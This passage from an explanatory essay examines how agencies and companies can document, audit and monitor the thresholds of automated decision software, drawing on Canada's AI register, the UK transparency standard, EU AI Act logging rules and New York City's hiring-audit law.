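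The guide also exempts software that only automates calculations, or that applies criteria from the law without replacing anyone's judgment. Officials could have described Robodebt's averaging as a calculation. The Australian officials who cancelled payments automatically might have considered their software exempt because they wrongly believed the law left nothing to judge.

By August 2024, Canadian agencies had published 22 impact assessments, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). In November 2025, the government released a register of 409 AI systems. These two numbers can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because many of the 409 systems are still in development or have nothing to do with decisions about people.

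*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the whole register. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organizations appear in it, and about a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses. Some entries identify a system as a pilot, but many describe classifying or summarizing cases without mentioning that the software can make mistakes. The fields Das and colleagues list include each system's purpose, users, supplier and results, but not its thresholds or past settings.

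The United Kingdom has public bodies publish a standard record for each algorithmic tool, explaining how it works and how it affects decisions. Computer Weekly reported that only seven records existed in March 2024, and that eight of 32 organizations told the National Audit Office they always or usually complied. The government then made the records mandatory for central departments. The total reached 59 by May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By 2026 it was 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI website.

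The same post reports that departments met a target of publishing records for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. This is progress, but the target left out the public bodies attached to departments, and a department could meet it without finding all of its tools. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also provides exemptions for information that could harm law enforcement or help people game a process, and these exemptions could cover a police threshold. Each record describes a tool at one time, so a reader could discover that a threshold had changed only by comparing an old record with a new one, and only if both gave the number.

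Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires a different kind of record. Providers must build their high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout the systems' lifetime. The logs must help people identify new risks and substantial modifications, according to the text in *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Such a log would show that the benefits office's program gave a claim a score of 74 and suspended the payment, but not necessarily who chose the threshold of 70, or why.

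Event logs can still reveal changes that a change log would miss, because they show scores and flags shifting even when nobody has edited the software. But according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers may delete them after six months unless a longer period is appropriate to the system's purpose or required by another law. The benefits office's rule changed over three years, so an analyst with six months of logs would see only the end of the change.

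These duties have not started yet. A regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The logging duty now begins on December 2, 2027 for uses such as welfare and policing, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### When the log is blank

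Even a perfect change log misses every shift that happens without a change to the system. When fraud at the hypothetical national agency fell from 4% to 1% of claims, the share of honest people among those it flagged rose from 60% to 86%, even though the system stayed the same.

The Australian payment cancellations became unlawful when Parliament changed the law, so a log of software changes would not have revealed the problem either. An agency could also log each new law or court ruling and state whether the software has to change. The Australian department would probably have written "no change needed", but its lawyers would then have had a specific claim to check against the software.

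### A threshold audit, step by step

An audit starts from the results, so it can find changes missing from the log. Suppose an auditor visits the national agency, which screens 100,000 claims a year.

The auditor first lists every number or instruction that determines what happens to a claim, and asks who is responsible for each one. The list includes the score that triggers a flag, any limit on the number of reviews, and the prompt if the agency uses a language model. The person responsible must have authority over the standard. If the only person anyone can name is the technician who typed it in, the auditor has already found a problem.

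The auditor next works out how much worse the threshold implies a missed fraud is than a wrong flag. The auditor picks 100 claims that score very close to the threshold and has officers investigate all of them. After fraud fell, about six would be fraudulent, so the threshold makes sense only if a missed fraud is almost sixteen times as bad as a wrong flag (94 divided by 6), compared with four times in the first year. If the sample contains six frauds, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 44, but that whole range is above four. The auditor can ask the director whether missing a fraud is that much worse than wrongly flagging someone.

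Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, explain why companies rarely ask how their fraud software weighs fraud losses against harm to honest customers. Fraud losses appear on a financial statement, while the harm to customers is spread out, delayed and often missing from the figures used to tune the model. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend that companies write down this cost ratio, have someone outside the model's team approve it, and keep its version history separate from the model's. If retraining then changed the ratio, the company would see a change of policy rather than a routine update.

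To measure the current errors, the auditor draws 200 flagged claims at random and has experienced officers investigate them without seeing the scores. In the first year about 60% would turn out to be honest. The standard error, which is the typical size of the difference between a sample and the truth, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 percentage points. After fraud fell, about 86% of the sample would be honest. A rise of 26 points is far too large to be chance.

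Missed frauds are harder to measure because they are rare among unflagged claims. In the first year the model missed 800 frauds among 92,000 unflagged claims, or about 0.9%, so 1,000 random checks would find about nine. Finding nine is consistent with roughly 400 to 1,600 missed frauds, so the model could be catching anywhere from 67% to 89% of all frauds. After fraud fell, 1,000 checks would find about two. The auditor can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed frauds are more common, and correcting for the uneven sampling in the calculation.

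The auditor also needs these figures for each group of claimants. If only 40 of the 200 flagged claims came from students, the standard error for students would be nearly 8 points, so the auditor needs to draw separate, larger samples for small groups.

Then the auditor runs the first year's claims through the present system to find out whether the software or the claimants changed. If the system flags the same 8,000 claims as before, the rise in honest claimants must come from the new claims. If it flags 10,000, the system has changed, and the auditor can look for the change in the log. This test works only if the agency kept the old claims as the system first received them and the supplier didn't use them to retrain the model. A model that has learned from the answers will look more accurate than it is.

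Finally, the auditor compares the error rate with the one somebody accepted. Suppose the director agreed in the first year that up to 60% of flagged people could be honest. The audit finds 86%, so the director has to raise the threshold, make a flag less harmful or accept the new figure. Often there will be no earlier figure, since most of the agencies Brauneis and Goodman contacted had no record of what would count as success. The audit may then be the first time anyone with authority has had to choose an acceptable error rate.

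Between audits, the agency can use the reviews its officers already do. It flags about 670 claims a month in the first year, so the monthly share of flagged claimants who are honest has a standard error of about 1.9 points. An alarm set three standard errors above 60%, at about 66%, will go off in most months once fraud has fallen to 3% of claims, well before fraud reaches 1%. But officers who trust the software too much will record some honest people as frauds and make the share look lower than it is, which is why the auditor's sample should hide the scores.

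### Watching a supplier's model from outside

An agency that rents its software may not be able to look inside it. Aldridge and Krawciw propose a way to detect changes in such a system by measuring how its decisions respond to costs. In their first example, a program decides how much to trade and trades less when trading is expensive. In its simplest form, the method takes the latest 20 periods and calculates

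−(1/20) × the sum of (cost − average cost) × (trade size − average trade size).

This number is larger when the program cuts its trades more sharply in response to rising costs. It is also an upper limit on how much the program would lose, by its own measure of success, if it had to act on a forecast of the cost instead of the actual cost. An alarm goes off when the number rises more than four standard deviations above its average from when the program behaved as approved.

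The data are entirely synthetic, so Aldridge and Krawciw knew exactly when the program's behavior changed. From period 300 it reacted six times as strongly to costs but stayed within its limit on trade size, so an ordinary check of that limit would have found nothing wrong. The alarm went off 55 periods later. A more exact version of the test, which reruns each decision with only the costs changed, took only seven periods, because the other influences on each decision cancel out. Such tests don't require access to the model's internal workings, so an agency could demand the right to run them in its contract with the supplier.

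Their second example is closer to a benefits office. A model screens payments in batches of 1,000 and declines those that seem likely to be fraudulent. After retraining, it begins to treat membership in a group that makes up 30% of customers as a sign of fraud, although the group commits no more fraud than anyone else. The company adjusts the threshold to keep the overall share of declined payments at 12.5%. The model now declines 25% of honest payments from the group and 5% from everyone else, whereas both rates were 11% before. Monitoring the overall decline rate and fraud losses raised no alarm in the next 200 batches.

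To detect this, Aldridge and Krawciw measure whether the model's mistakes are close calls. Before each decision, the model predicts what declining the payment would cost. For each mistake, u is how far the prediction would have had to move toward the true cost to flip the decision, as a fraction of the distance between the two. It is small for close calls and large for confident mistakes. The monitor tracks the average of 1 − u, giving more weight to mistakes where the prediction was further off. This average fell from 0.769 to 0.745 and triggered an alarm after 13 batches.

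That is a small movement for a monitor to rely on. The alarm was set at three standard deviations. In repeated simulations, raising it to five caused the monitor to miss about 20% of changes. Even at three, it missed 17% of changes that were about a third weaker.

If the company already suspected that the group was getting worse treatment, it could find out faster by counting. Each batch contains about 290 honest payments from the group, so a rise from 11% to 25% would stand out in the first batch. The monitor is more useful when nobody suspects a particular group, because it can raise an alarm without any information about groups. An analyst can then calculate the same average for each group to find out who is affected.

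Both approaches require the company to know which declined payments were honest. The simulation provides this information, but a real company would struggle to get it, because it learns about fraud mostly from disputed payments, and nobody disputes a payment that never went through. A benefits agency has the opposite problem, because it investigates the claims it flags and knows little about the others. The company and the agency would both need random checks to get the missing information.

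A badly set alarm threshold can also make a monitor useless. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, a common way of setting the threshold triggered mild alarms for roughly 90% of the highest-risk agents that were behaving normally. Staff who get that many false alarms are likely to start ignoring them.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 5, 2023, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced a law on software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the software. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes this as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

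The required audit covers only part of what a threshold audit would. It compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If the software selects 40% of men and 32% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. If the employer raised the cut-off the next year so that the software selected 20% of men and 16% of women, the ratio would still be 0.8. Someone who compared the two years' selection rates could notice the change, but the employer would not have to explain it. The law also doesn't require anyone to check whether the software rejected people who could have done the job, or to name the person who chose the cut-off.

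Employers also judge for themselves whether the law applies to them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight could conclude that it needs no audit. Soon after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported that searches and tips had turned up public audit results from only five companies. Outsiders couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because they didn't know how much weight each employer gave to its software.

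In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department relied on complaints, but three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

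The 17 are potential violations, and some may prove harmless. But the gap between one and 17 suggests that the department was mostly checking whether companies had published something. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and interviews with employers. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they won't deter employers who expect the department to miss the violation.

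The city has had similar trouble keeping track of its own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from a 2023 audit and still relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more fully, using more software, or both. Without a complete inventory, an auditor can't finish the first step, listing the thresholds and their owners.

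### Cost, gaming and consequences

Audits take staff time. Checking 1,000 unflagged claims would add about an eighth to the 8,000 reviews that the national agency's officers already do in a year. It would also mean investigating people whom nobody suspected. A small town's benefits office might find this too expensive. Several offices that use the same model could share the work of rerunning old claims on each new version, but each would still have to check its own claimants, because the amount of fraud differs from place to place.

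Critics of publication worry that people will use the results to game the system. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that fraudsters can learn a model's threshold just by trying different transactions and seeing which are declined. A published threshold could help someone who can also see their own score. But an agency can publish its error rates, the cost ratio and the name of the responsible official without revealing which facts raise a score.

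Managers and suppliers can game an audit. If a supplier knows which old claims the auditor will rerun, it can train the model to give the expected answers on those claims, so the agency should keep some of them secret. A manager who has to limit the share of honest people among those flagged can flag only the most obvious cases and let more fraud through, so the agency also needs a limit on missed fraud.

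An organization can also audit its software and keep the findings to itself. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers carry out a "privileged review" of their bias audits, which could keep the findings confidential. This may lead employers to fix faults they would otherwise have avoided looking for, but applicants whom the software wrongly rejected may never find out.

Even a thorough audit doesn't oblige anyone to act. British police chiefs knew from laboratory tests that their face-matching software was biased when they restored the lower threshold in 2024. Canada's directive lets the Treasury Board decide what should happen to a department that breaks the rules. An agency could instead set the consequence in advance, as it would by giving a change in its log an expiry date. For example, suppose an audit found more errors than the director had accepted. If the director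 did not approve a new limit within 30 days, the program would keep scoring claims but could no longer suspend a payment until an officer had read the file. The director could still approve the higher error rate, but if the agency had to publish that approval, claimants would know whom to ask for the reasons.
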